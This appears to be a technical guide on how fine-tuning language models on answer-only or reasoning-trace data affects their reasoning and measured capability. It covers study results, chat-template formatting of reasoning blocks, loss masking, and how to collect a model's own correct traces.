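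McNemar's test needs one result per task from each model. If each model attempts a task several times, the evaluator can either reduce those attempts to one result, for example by majority vote, or calculate the difference in success rate on each task and estimate the uncertainty in the average difference. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so five attempts at each of 200 tasks do not count as 1,000 independent tasks.

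The test also accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks and the randomness of the responses. A second training run could produce a different model, as it did for Niyigaba and colleagues, so evaluators should repeat the training if they can.

Each model should be tested with the prompt that works best for it on the development tasks. Fine-tuning can change which prompt works best. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of questions about industrial equipment, models trained on written reasoning mostly did best when the prompt simply asked for an answer. Testing a fine-tuned model only with the baseline's prompt could therefore make it look worse than it is.

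### What the older experiments found

The best-known evidence comes from models that reason when asked, all now several generations old. The results help explain how the loss can happen, but we can't use them to predict how large it would be in a current model.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks so that it learns to follow instructions in general. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google introduced the Flan 2022 collection, with more than 1,800 tasks, some of which include written reasoning. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues used it to train a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, then repeated the training, leaving out one ingredient each time. They tested the resulting models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that were not in the training data, with prompts that asked for reasoning.

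| Left out of the training | Score with no examples in the prompt | Score with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| Written reasoning | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Tasks with question and answer swapped | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Balancing between data sources | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Prompts that contain examples | 18.6 | 23.3 |

Leaving out the written reasoning cut the BIG-Bench Hard score by about half with no examples in the prompt and by two-thirds with examples. It made almost no difference on tasks that resembled the training data (73.3 instead of 73.8 without examples), so an evaluator who tested only those tasks would have missed the loss. Leaving out parts of the training mix that had nothing to do with reasoning lowered the BIG-Bench Hard scores about as much, so the fall may reflect a generally weaker mix. All of these models were also fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't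 show that any of them fell below the original model's prompted score.

Fu and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning. They had GPT-3.5 write 40 solutions to each of the 7,000 GSM8K training questions and kept the roughly 130,000 correct ones. They put these into four formats, with or without solved examples in the prompt and with or without reasoning steps in the response, and trained FlanT5 models on the mixture. The 11-billion-parameter model improved from 16.1% to 27.1% on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, its score fell from 47.4% to 19.6% when it answered immediately, and from 41.8% to zero when it was prompted to reason.

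The 3-billion-parameter model had already fallen to zero on BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning after 10,000 training examples, while its mathematics was still improving. Fu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a small model, because its capacity is limited, loses general abilities as it gains a specific one. But many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score well above zero. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers the grader could recognise, which is different from reasoning badly.

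The training mix included plenty of step-by-step working, so this was not a test of answer-only data. Fine-tuning on data with reasoning can also lower scores. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the 11-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.7% to 35.6%.

The format of the training prompts also determined which abilities the model kept. When Fu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on prompts without worked examples, it got better at such prompts but gradually lost its ability to use examples. Training on prompts with examples improved performance both with and without them. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar effect on MMLU when they left prompts with examples out of the training data. The score with examples in the test prompt fell from 52.4 to 38.7, while the score without them fell only from 50.3 to 47.3. If the best baseline prompt contains worked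 examples and the training data contains none, the evaluator should therefore test the fine-tuned model both with and without them.

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) came closer to testing answer-only data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one dataset at a time. The training examples included worked steps for GSM8K, but only answers for MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, and CosmosQA, which tests common sense. They then tested every model on these datasets, with and without a prompt to reason, and on MedMCQA, a second medical set.

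The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The scores before training were calculated from the changes that Lobo and colleagues report.

| Training data | Test | Before, direct answer | Before, with reasoning | After, direct answer | After, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, answers only | MedQA | 53.0 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| MedQA, answers only | GSM8K | 50.7 | 80.2 | 19.1 | 69.8 |
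| CosmosQA, answers only | CosmosQA | 83.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 61.8 |
| CosmosQA, answers only | MedQA | 53.0 | 64.2 | 50.1 | 16.0 |
| CosmosQA, answers only | GSM8K | 50.7 | 80.2 | 30.4 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K, with worked steps | GSM8K | 50.7 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 67.8 |

The first row shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Training on MedQA raised the model's direct-answer score by 5.4 points. But the original model scored 64.2% when prompted to reason, and the fine-tuned model's best score was 58.4%, so the fine-tuned result understated the model's ability by almost six points. On CosmosQA, by contrast, reasoning hadn't helped the original model, and training on answers alone raised its score from 83.6% to 90.0%.

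The habit of answering directly also seems to have spread to mathematics. After training on medical answers, Llama's GSM8K score fell from 50.7% to 19.1% when the prompt asked for a direct answer. When the prompt asked for steps, the trained model scored 69.8%, 10 points below the original model with the same prompt. The direct score may have fallen because the original model often wrote some working even when asked for a direct answer, and the training stopped it from doing so.

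In the GSM8K row, the model trained on worked solutions rather than final answers alone, yet its score with reasoning still fell from 80.2% to 67.8%. The dataset's solutions are short, and imitating them may have replaced a more careful method the model already had. This fits the general problem with SFT on demonstrations that are worse than the model's own method.

Some of Llama's lower scores probably reflect broken responses. After training on CosmosQA, it scored 16.0% on MedQA with reasoning, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Lobo and colleagues print a response in which a fine-tuned model repeats, step after step, that the patient has a serious condition that needs immediate attention, a problem that a higher token limit wouldn't fix.

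The larger models lost much less. Across the eight combinations of answer-only training data and test, accuracy with reasoning fell by an average of 19 points for Llama and 4 points for GPT-3.5, and stayed about the same for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 still had one large drop, from 74.8% to 60.4% on GSM8K after training on MedQA. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. But size wasn't the only difference, because they trained the GPT models through OpenAI's service, while they compressed Llama and trained only a small set of added weights. Llama's accuracy with reasoning fell in every combination at all three numbers of added weights they tested.

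### Where fine-tuning came out ahead

More recent comparisons mostly favour fine-tuning. *MathShikkha* (2026) tested models on mathematics in Bangla. Fine-tuning on either bare answers or written reasoning generally did better than few-shot prompting with worked examples. Fine-tuning on written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 37.11% to 47.42%, and Mathstral-7B's from 6.19% to 43.64%.

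*MathShikkha* gives scores from before and after training for four models, which started between 6% and 37% and all finished between 43% and 49%. This suggests that training supplied something most of them lacked, perhaps the ability to handle mathematics in Bangla or to answer in the expected format. A mathematics model that scores 6% before training is probably failing at something other than arithmetic. Fine-tuning can improve such a model more than one that already does well with a good prompt.

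The same is true of very weak models. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on three versions of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Fine-tuning scored more than 30 points higher. GPT-2 is poor at following prompts, and judging a review takes no written steps, so there was little reasoning for fine-tuning to remove.

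Other studies compare answer-only training with training on written reasoning, but don't settle how either compares with a strong prompt. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* found that whether the reasoning helped depended on the model, and recommends trying direct answers first because they cost less. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) found that the effect also depended on the task. When models learned to analyse arguments, leaving out the reasoning severely reduced their ability to detect claims but barely affected their ability to classify evidence. An evaluator trying to find a model's limits should be wary of choosing answer-only training just because it costs less.

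A quick check before training is to measure how much reasoning helps the prompted model on the development tasks. For Llama-3-8B, reasoning raised the score by 11 points on MedQA, where answer-only training did worse than the prompted model, and lowered it by 6 points on CosmosQA, where answer-only training did better. A large benefit from reasoning suggests that answer-only training may fall below the prompted model, but Mendi and Bent's results show that it does not always do so.

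## Formatting answer-only data for models with a built-in reasoning block

Answer-only data contains no text for a reasoning model's reasoning block. An evaluator who trains on such data must either include an empty block or omit the block. Software usually determines which format is used, so the choice is easy to miss, even though it can change a fine-tuned model's score by more than 30 points.

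The chat template is a script that comes with the model and turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model reads. It adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. For a reasoning model, it also puts markers around the reasoning trace. When a training example has no trace, some templates insert an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one, while others omit both.

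Suppose the question in a training example is how many moles of carbon dioxide form when two moles of propane burn completely, and the response is "6". The table shows the sequence in each format.

| Part of the sequence | With an empty block | With no block |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the markers around it | Trained on, unless masked | Trained on, unless masked |
| Marker that opens the reasoning block | Trained on | Absent |
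| Marker that closes the reasoning block | Trained on | Absent |
| "6" | Trained on | Trained on |
| Marker that ends the response | Trained on | Trained on |

Both formats train the model not to reason, but at different points in the sequence. With an empty block, this happens at the closing marker. The model would normally start its trace there, so it gives an immediate closing marker a low probability. If that probability is 1%, the marker adds 4.6 nats to the loss, and training reduces this loss by teaching the model to close the block immediately after opening it. With no block, it happens at the first token of the answer, where the model would normally open its block.

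The template also matters at test time. Some templates insert the opening marker, so the model always starts its response inside the block. If the training examples had no block, the model has to continue from a marker that never appeared during fine-tuning.

### Four reasoning models trained on chemistry

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* tests both formats on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B writes the whole reasoning block itself, and its template inserts an empty block by default when an example has no trace. The templates for the other three models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B, leave the block out by default. Olmo-3-7B's template writes the opening marker at test time. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

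The training data had 2,674 chemistry questions. Each response gave an explanation and then the final answer, with nothing marked as a trace. The data isn't quite answer-only, because the model could still do some reasoning in the visible response. The researchers trained a small set of added weights for three passes through the data, with two runs per setting. They tested each model on 256 questions from each of three sets: new chemistry questions, GSM8K, and EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems. Responses could be up to about 32,000 tokens long.

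Their main measure was the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty trace that can be separated from the answer. They sorted the other responses into three kinds:

- An empty trace has both markers but nothing between them.
- A missing trace is one that the software cannot find at all.
- A truncated trace starts but never finishes, either because the response reaches the token limit or because the model ends it without closing the block.

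They also calculated accuracy for only the responses with valid traces. The table gives overall accuracy and valid reasoning rates before and after training, in per cent. With 256 questions, most accuracy figures are uncertain by about 5 to 7 points either way.

| Model | Training format | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
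| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| | Empty block (default) | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| | No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 23.8 | 83.6 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| | Empty block | 22.9 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| | No block (default) | 19.9 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 32.4 | 57.4 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| | Empty block | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
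| | No block (default) | 54.5 | 0.2 | 69.9 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 34.0 | 73.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| | Empty block | 51.4 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| | No block (default) | 53.5 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 99.4 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing any valid traces in both formats, yet their accuracy rose from about 30% to 50–57%. Losing the trace therefore does not always lower the score. The models may have been able to do enough reasoning in the explanation included in each response, or the questions may not have needed much reasoning.

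Part of the gain comes from a low starting point. Before training, 27% of the two models' chemistry traces were truncated, and every truncated response counted as wrong. When Qwen3-8B finished its trace, it was right 39.6% of the time, still well below the 54.1% it reached after training. Nemotron-7B was right 46.5% of the time when it finished its trace and at most 53.5% of the time after training, a difference within the uncertainty. The researchers didn't search for a better prompt, and one that led to shorter traces might have raised both baselines.

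Llama-R1-8B scored lower on chemistry with the format that preserved its reasoning traces. With an empty block, it kept valid traces in 71% of responses and answered 43% of the questions correctly, compared with almost no valid traces and 55% correct with no block. An evaluator who chose the format by valid reasoning rate alone would have understated the model's chemistry score by 11 points.

The default format wasn't a safe choice either. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B all kept more of their reasoning traces with their non-default format. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy was also 33 points lower with the default format than with an empty block.

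### How quickly the traces disappeared, and where

With an empty reasoning block, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700 of 2,000, in both training runs. Each step used four examples, so most traces had disappeared after about 1,600 examples, before the model had seen the whole dataset once. This fits the earlier argument that a model learns the format before it learns much about the answers. Lower learning rates, which make each weight update smaller, generally preserved traces for longer, but the models also learned less chemistry.

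The loss was usually greatest on the kind of task the model had trained on. After chemistry training with an empty reasoning block, Qwen3-8B still produced valid traces for 92% of the programming problems, almost as many as before. After training on mathematics word problems instead, it lost all its traces on GSM8K and most on chemistry, but far fewer on programming. Training on code caused the greatest loss on programming. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's account of mistaken task inference predicts this pattern, because it implies that the old behaviour should survive best on prompts least like the training data.

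The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, which lost its chemistry traces just as quickly while its accuracy improved. They ran this test and each test on other training data only once. The results show that the problem isn't limited to one model size or subject, but they don't show how common it is in much larger models.

### Accuracy with and without a valid trace

Qwen3-8B's GSM8K result looks like the opposite case, in which losing the trace did lower the score. After training with an empty block, it produced valid traces for 60% of the questions and got 80% right overall. Where the trace was valid, it got 98% right. If v is the valid reasoning rate, A the overall accuracy and R the accuracy with a valid trace, the accuracy on the remaining responses is

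(A − vR) / (1 − v) = (0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 = 0.53

or 51% with the unrounded figures. It is tempting to conclude that the model gets 98% right when it reasons and about half right when it doesn't, so the missing reasoning caused the errors. The split doesn't prove this, for two reasons.

First, the model rather than the researchers determined which questions got a valid trace. If it tends to lose the trace on harder questions, it would score lower on them anyway. Some evidence suggests that keeping the trace depends on the question and is not random. At the end of one run, 152 questions had both a valid trace and a correct answer, and about 147 of these had already had both 400 steps earlier.

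Harder questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Before training, Qwen3-8B got 95.3% of the same 256 questions right, so it missed only about 12. Even if all 12 were among the roughly 102 questions that later lacked a valid trace, the original model would still have got about 88% of that group right. The fine-tuned model got about 51%, so training made it worse on those questions.

The second reason is that the remaining responses include two different failures. About 22% of all responses had an empty trace and 18% had a truncated one. A truncated response has no separate final answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Olmo-3-7B's GSM8K results confirm this. With no reasoning block in its training data, 44.9% of its responses had valid traces and 92.2% of those were correct. That gives 41.4%, exactly its overall accuracy, so its truncated responses, more than half the total, added no correct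 answers.

If Qwen3-8B's truncated responses also scored zero, all its correct answers without a valid trace must have come from responses with empty traces. The table shows the result of this calculation.

| Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, after training with an empty block | Share of responses | Accuracy | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 60.2% | 98.4% | 59.2 points |
| Empty trace | 21.7% | about 93% | 20.3 points |
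| Truncated trace | 18.2% | 0% | 0 points |

The model did almost as well when it skipped the trace as when it wrote one. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from traces that it started but did not finish. Truncated traces rose 16.6 points, from 1.6% to 18.2% of responses, while accuracy fell 15.8 points. In this case, it would help more to find out why the traces didn't finish than to restore the skipped reasoning, which is what an evaluator who saw only the 60% valid reasoning rate would probably try to do.

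The researchers did this for Olmo-3-7B. After the model was trained with no block, 41.8% of its chemistry responses in one run were truncated, nearly all because they reached the token limit. On GSM8K, 55.1% were truncated, but only 0.4% had reached the limit. The model ended the other truncated responses while the reasoning block was still open. A higher token limit might therefore help on chemistry but would do almost nothing for GSM8K.

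Olmo-3-7B's template may be partly responsible, because it opens the reasoning block at test time. A model trained to write a response and stop might do so inside the open block. If so, some of these responses contain a correct answer inside the block, where the grader doesn't check, so an evaluator should read a sample of them. The template can't be the whole explanation, because the same failure was even more common after training on examples with complete traces.

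Valid reasoning traces don't guarantee a good score. Llama-R1-8B scored 86% on GSM8K before training and about 70% right after training in either format, although one format left valid traces in every response and the other in only 59%. Since the model lost 16 points even when every trace was valid, training must have harmed something other than its tendency to write a trace.

For Qwen3-8B, the quality of the remaining traces seems to have changed little. GPT-5-mini checked 100 valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after, and judged 94% and 92% correct, respectively. This was a small check by another language model, and a correct trace isn't necessarily what produced the answer. To test whether a missing trace caused an error, an evaluator has to open the reasoning block for the model on the same questions and see whether its answers improve.

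### Masking the empty block or filling it

An evaluator can keep the empty block in the training examples without training the model to write it. A loss mask excludes the block's tokens from the loss. The model still reads them, so the loss on the example becomes

L = −log p(a | x, empty block)

where x is the question and a is the visible response. Training now teaches the model what to write after an empty block, without rewarding it for leaving the block empty. At test time it can still fill the block, although the updates may affect its reasoning indirectly.

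*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* compares two loss masks, one that excludes only the empty reasoning block from the loss and one that also excludes the question, so that the model trains on the response alone. The researchers also tried filling the block with traces from a teacher model. They gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct response and asked for a concise summary of the reasoning. After two attempts, they had traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and they kept the rest without traces.

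| Model | Training method | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block masked | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| | Response alone | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| | Teacher traces | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block masked | 20.7 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| | Response alone | 31.8 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
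| | Teacher traces | 10.9 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block masked | 41.8 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 100.0 |
| | Response alone | 38.9 | 53.7 | 77.5 | 99.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 55.3 | 98.2 | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block masked | 44.3 | 75.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| | Response alone | 50.0 | 82.0 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 44.7 | 97.9 | 92.8 | 100.0 |

Masking worked best for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. With masking, at least 75% of each model's chemistry responses contained valid reasoning traces, compared with none in either unmasked format. Masking also restored Qwen3-8B's full GSM8K score, but so did leaving out the reasoning block.

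For the other two models, masking looks better only when compared with their default format. Llama-R1-8B kept more chemistry traces with an unmasked empty block (71%) than with either mask (62% and 54%). Olmo-3-7B's GSM8K score was also higher with the unmasked empty block (75%) than with the masks (65% and 50%). Much of the apparent benefit of masking in these models may come from switching to an empty block. It is unclear why training on the empty block would do less harm than masking it, since the loss seems to imply the opposite.

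Keeping the traces did not clearly raise chemistry scores. Qwen3-8B scored 43% and 45% with masks, compared with 54% without any traces. Truncation explains most of this difference, because the masked models were right 53% to 54% of the time when they finished their traces. With teacher traces, Qwen3-8B scored 51% and Llama-R1-8B scored 55%, about the same as their best scores without traces. Only Olmo-3-7B may have gained, scoring 32% when trained on the response alone, compared with 23% with a plain empty block.

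Teacher traces restored nearly all of the block structure in three models but not in Olmo-3-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.5% before training to 21.1%, lower than with any other method. In one run, 78.9% of its GSM8K responses were truncated before reaching the token limit, although the teacher's examples included the marker that closes the block. The few valid traces still led to correct answers 96% of the time. The researchers suggest that the RL in Olmo-3-7B's earlier training may interact badly with SFT, but they did not test this.

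Stopping earlier would have prevented much of the damage. When Olmo-3-7B reached its best chemistry score with each method, its GSM8K accuracy was 60% with teacher traces, 80% with no block and 88% with an empty block. By the end of training, it had fallen to 21%, 41% and 75%. An evaluator should therefore save several versions during training and compare them on the development tasks. The best format differed between models, so it is also worth trying more than one on a small part of the data before the main run.

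### Thinking mode and the required output

Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off, often with a setting called thinking mode. *GRADE* used this setting in Qwen3-14B and found a sharp drop in one fine-tuned model's score when reasoning was on. The task was to judge whether a mathematics tutor's reply recognised a student's mistake, using the labels "yes", "no" and "to some extent". The scores are again macro-F1.

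| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| After fine-tuning with 1,000 extra synthetic examples | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The second row matters most for an evaluator. After its empty trace, the fine-tuned model often solved the student's mathematics problem instead of giving a label. Its score of 0.22 is lower than a program would get by always choosing the most common label. If that label covers 78% of the examples, as it did in the original dataset, the program would score about 0.29. Scores on the other three judgements tested, such as whether the tutor gave useful guidance, also fell to between 0.24 and 0.29. The low scores probably reflect a failure to produce the required output, so they are weak evidence of how well the model could judge tutors.

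The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning reasoning on, however, because the researchers also used a different prompt in that setting, which told the model to think step by step. They listed fine-tuning with reasoning on as a separate set of runs but didn't say whether the training examples contained an empty reasoning block or none. Their learning rate was also 20 times the one in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, where higher rates made traces disappear faster.

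The token limit is also uncertain. When the researchers rule it out as the cause, they mention a maximum of 1,024 new tokens, but their description of the method gives 64. If the limit was 64, a model that started solving the mathematics problem would rarely have had room to reach a label.

The recovery in the last row is hard to explain by reasoning alone. The extra examples were one-sentence tutor replies with labels, written by Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on and added to make the rarer labels more common. *GRADE* does not describe adding reasoning traces to the training responses, yet the model scored 0.72 with reasoning on, and every response had a recognisable label. More examples may have fixed the output format, or the two training sets may have differed in some formatting detail.

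Whatever the cause, testing only with reasoning on would suggest that fine-tuning had destroyed the skill, while testing with it off shows a gain of 0.10 over the best score before fine-tuning, 0.62. Mendi and Bent's smaller model also did better with reasoning off after training on bare decisions, so evaluators should test a fine-tuned model in both modes.

### What model developers recommend

Developers' advice depends on whether the fine-tuned model is meant to keep reasoning. ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a training library from Alibaba's ModelScope platform, assumes that it is. For data without traces, the guide recommends inserting an empty reasoning block and masking it, and states that this also works for models like DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's documentation gives the same advice. A sample script for newer models in ms-swift's *Qwen3.5 最佳实践* ("best practices") also adds and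 masks an empty block.

The guide's second option is to turn off Qwen3's reasoning with an instruction in each training question. The model already leaves its reasoning block empty when given this instruction, so the empty block should add little to the loss, and training puts less pressure on the model to change when it reasons. The evaluator can leave the instruction out at test time. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* did not test this option. ms-swift also suggests using a Qwen3 model to generate responses with reasoning traces and mixing them into the training data.

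Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* also recommends adding an empty block when fine-tuning the larger Gemma 4 models on data without traces, but for a different purpose. These models sometimes write a trace even with thinking turned off, so Google added an empty block to the template for that mode. Putting the same block in the training examples makes them match that template. The guide doesn't claim that this preserves reasoning when thinking is on.

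The chat template doesn't necessarily add the empty reasoning block to training examples. Hugging Face's *Fix chat_template*, a user's proposed correction for two of the Gemma 4 models, points out that the template added the block when the model was about to respond but not to responses already in the conversation. Training examples contain finished responses, so they would have lacked a block that was present at test time. An evaluator can catch such a mismatch by printing one complete training sequence and one complete test prompt and comparing them token by token, noting which tokens the loss includes.

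In its tuning guide for the Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud explains that the model learns from the training data to omit its thinking process, and suggests setting the thinking budget, the number of tokens allowed for reasoning, to zero or its lowest value. According to the guide, this can improve performance on the tuned task and reduce costs. This may suit a company that wants a cheap classifier, and the chemistry results show that accuracy can rise without a reasoning trace. But an evaluator who follows this advice still needs to measure a prompted score at a full thinking budget.

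## Adding reasoning to the training examples

If bare answers teach a model to skip its working, the obvious remedy is to train it on demonstrations that include the working. With a reasoning trace r before the answer a, the loss on a demonstration becomes

L = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

Starting with working no longer raises the loss, and the model learns to give the answer with the trace already written.

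This only helps if the trace comes first. Many datasets give the answer and then explain it, which makes the loss

L = −log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a)

The first term is the loss on answer-only data. The model still has to produce the answer straight after the question, and the explanation comes too late to affect it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier research generally found no gain in accuracy from requiring explanations after the answer. An evaluator can often cut phrases that give the answer away, such as "B is correct because", and then move the explanation in front of the answer.

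### Where worked examples come from

Experts can supply methods that the model would never find, and for some specialised tasks only they can write a correct solution. But they write for readers, so their polished solutions leave out the dead ends, the checks and any step that seems obvious. A model that imitates such a solution has to write the first step immediately, even though the expert may have taken an hour to find it. This may be part of why training on GSM8K's written solutions hurt Llama-3-8B.

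People's explanations can also be poor. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer explanations from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to those written by people. Zelikman and colleagues conclude only that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that GPT-J reasoned as well as a person. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which solutions paraphrased by a language model worked better as training data than solutions written by hand, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

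A stronger model can write reasoning traces in bulk, including the false starts and checks that experts leave out. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) points to several public datasets of such traces and argues that smaller models can learn to reason well from them through SFT without RL. These datasets are therefore attractive for training a model that doesn't yet reason, but results are mixed for models that already do. An evaluator testing the most capable model available also has no stronger model to write the traces.

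The third source is the tested model itself, working under its best prompt. Its correct attempts are easy to collect, and training on them doesn't require the model to change its style. But they can't contain a method the model never uses, so they are more useful for preserving a skill than for teaching a new one.

### Why another writer's text can lower the score

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on the same 1,000 traces from s1, a public dataset of hard problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five sets of mathematics problems and average response length in tokens.

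| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3 | 51.4 | 19,699 | 11,911 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.7 | 43.4 | 13,786 | 13,772 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.3 | 51.8 | 12,671 | 13,344 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.6 | 57.2 | 12,737 | 12,674 |

The three R1-Distill models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If "S1.1" in the study refers to the revised edition of s1, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the new traces too, so these models were training on the kind of text they already produced. Their responses stayed about as long, and their scores rose. Qwen3 normally wrote much longer traces. Training shortened its responses by 40% and lowered its accuracy by 8 points. It had also started with the highest score, so its score had the most room to fall.

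Shorter responses probably don't explain the whole drop. Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3 on its own traces, many of them deliberately shortened. Its responses then averaged 12,994 tokens, not much longer than after training on the outside traces, but it scored 56.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, training on the outside traces lowered its score from 62.7% to 50.4%, while training on its own shortened traces left it at 61.9%.

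Unfamiliar text probably does this for two reasons. First, another writer's trace differs from the model's own in thousands of small choices, such as notation, step size and how often to check a result. SFT penalizes every difference, so much of the training goes into changing the style, and those updates alter the same weights that do the reasoning. Second, the model has to continue from its own text at test time. A model that has learned to open a problem as a stronger model would may reach a point from which only the stronger model could continue, and the demonstrations contain no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

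Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible response the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Ordinary SFT on demonstrations moved a Qwen model 1.26 nats. When the original model instead saw the relevant demonstration in its prompt, it answered every question correctly and its behaviour moved only 0.68 nats. Much of the change from SFT was therefore unnecessary for getting the answers right.

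For agents that operate websites, *Weasel* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's traces can destabilise training and sometimes leave the model worse than before. Its remedy is to keep the expert's action but have the tested model write the reasoning that leads to it.

### Collecting the model's own correct attempts

Before sampling anything, the evaluator sets aside the test and development tasks, along with any training task that is a near-copy of one of them. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

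1. Run the model several times on each training task with its best prompt, leaving enough room for the longest traces.
2. Check each final answer and discard the wrong ones.
3. Read a sample of the remaining traces, or have another model grade them, and discard those whose steps don't support the answer.
4. Delete near-identical traces.
5. Limit how many traces each easy task contributes, and make more attempts at the hard ones.

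Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because a model can guess correctly. A model guessing at random on a five-option question has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of getting at least one of eight attempts right. Training on that response would teach the model to write plausible text before a guess. Shenfeld and colleagues built one of their training sets by sampling up to eight responses per question from GPT-4o and keeping one with the right answer. They got a usable response for every question, but the questions were multiple-choice, so a few of those responses may have been lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are even more likely on yes-or-no questions, where Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

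Choosing tokens more randomly produces more varied attempts, but Zelikman and colleagues found that it also increased the number of correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the working that the model learned to write became nonsensical. According to Yu and colleagues, one study improved results by choosing traces whose steps were relevant to the problem and followed from one another, rather than filtering by the final answer alone.

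The prompt stored with each trace also matters. Zelikman and colleagues collected traces using a prompt with solved examples, and keeping those examples in the training prompts raised the fine-tuned model's score on everyday questions from 60.9% to 68.8%. If the evaluator plans to test with solved examples in the prompt, at least some of the training data should include them.

### Hard tasks drop out

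If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the probability of getting at least one correct trace from n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Tasks that the model rarely solves often yield nothing to train on, as the table shows.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct trace in 8 attempts | Average number of correct traces in 8 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
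| 40% | 98% | 3.2 | 6 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.6 | 14 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.4 | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 | 299 |

Suppose the evaluator samples eight traces per task, and the model's success rate is 40% on 500 tasks and 5% on another 500. Keeping every correct trace gives about 1,600 from the easier tasks and 200 from the harder ones. Keeping one correct trace per solved task gives about 492 and 168, which is more balanced but still favors the easier tasks. The model then trains mostly on tasks that need little reasoning, although the hard tasks usually matter more in a capability test. A low token limit during sampling worsens the imbalance by removing the longest traces, which tend to come from the hardest tasks.

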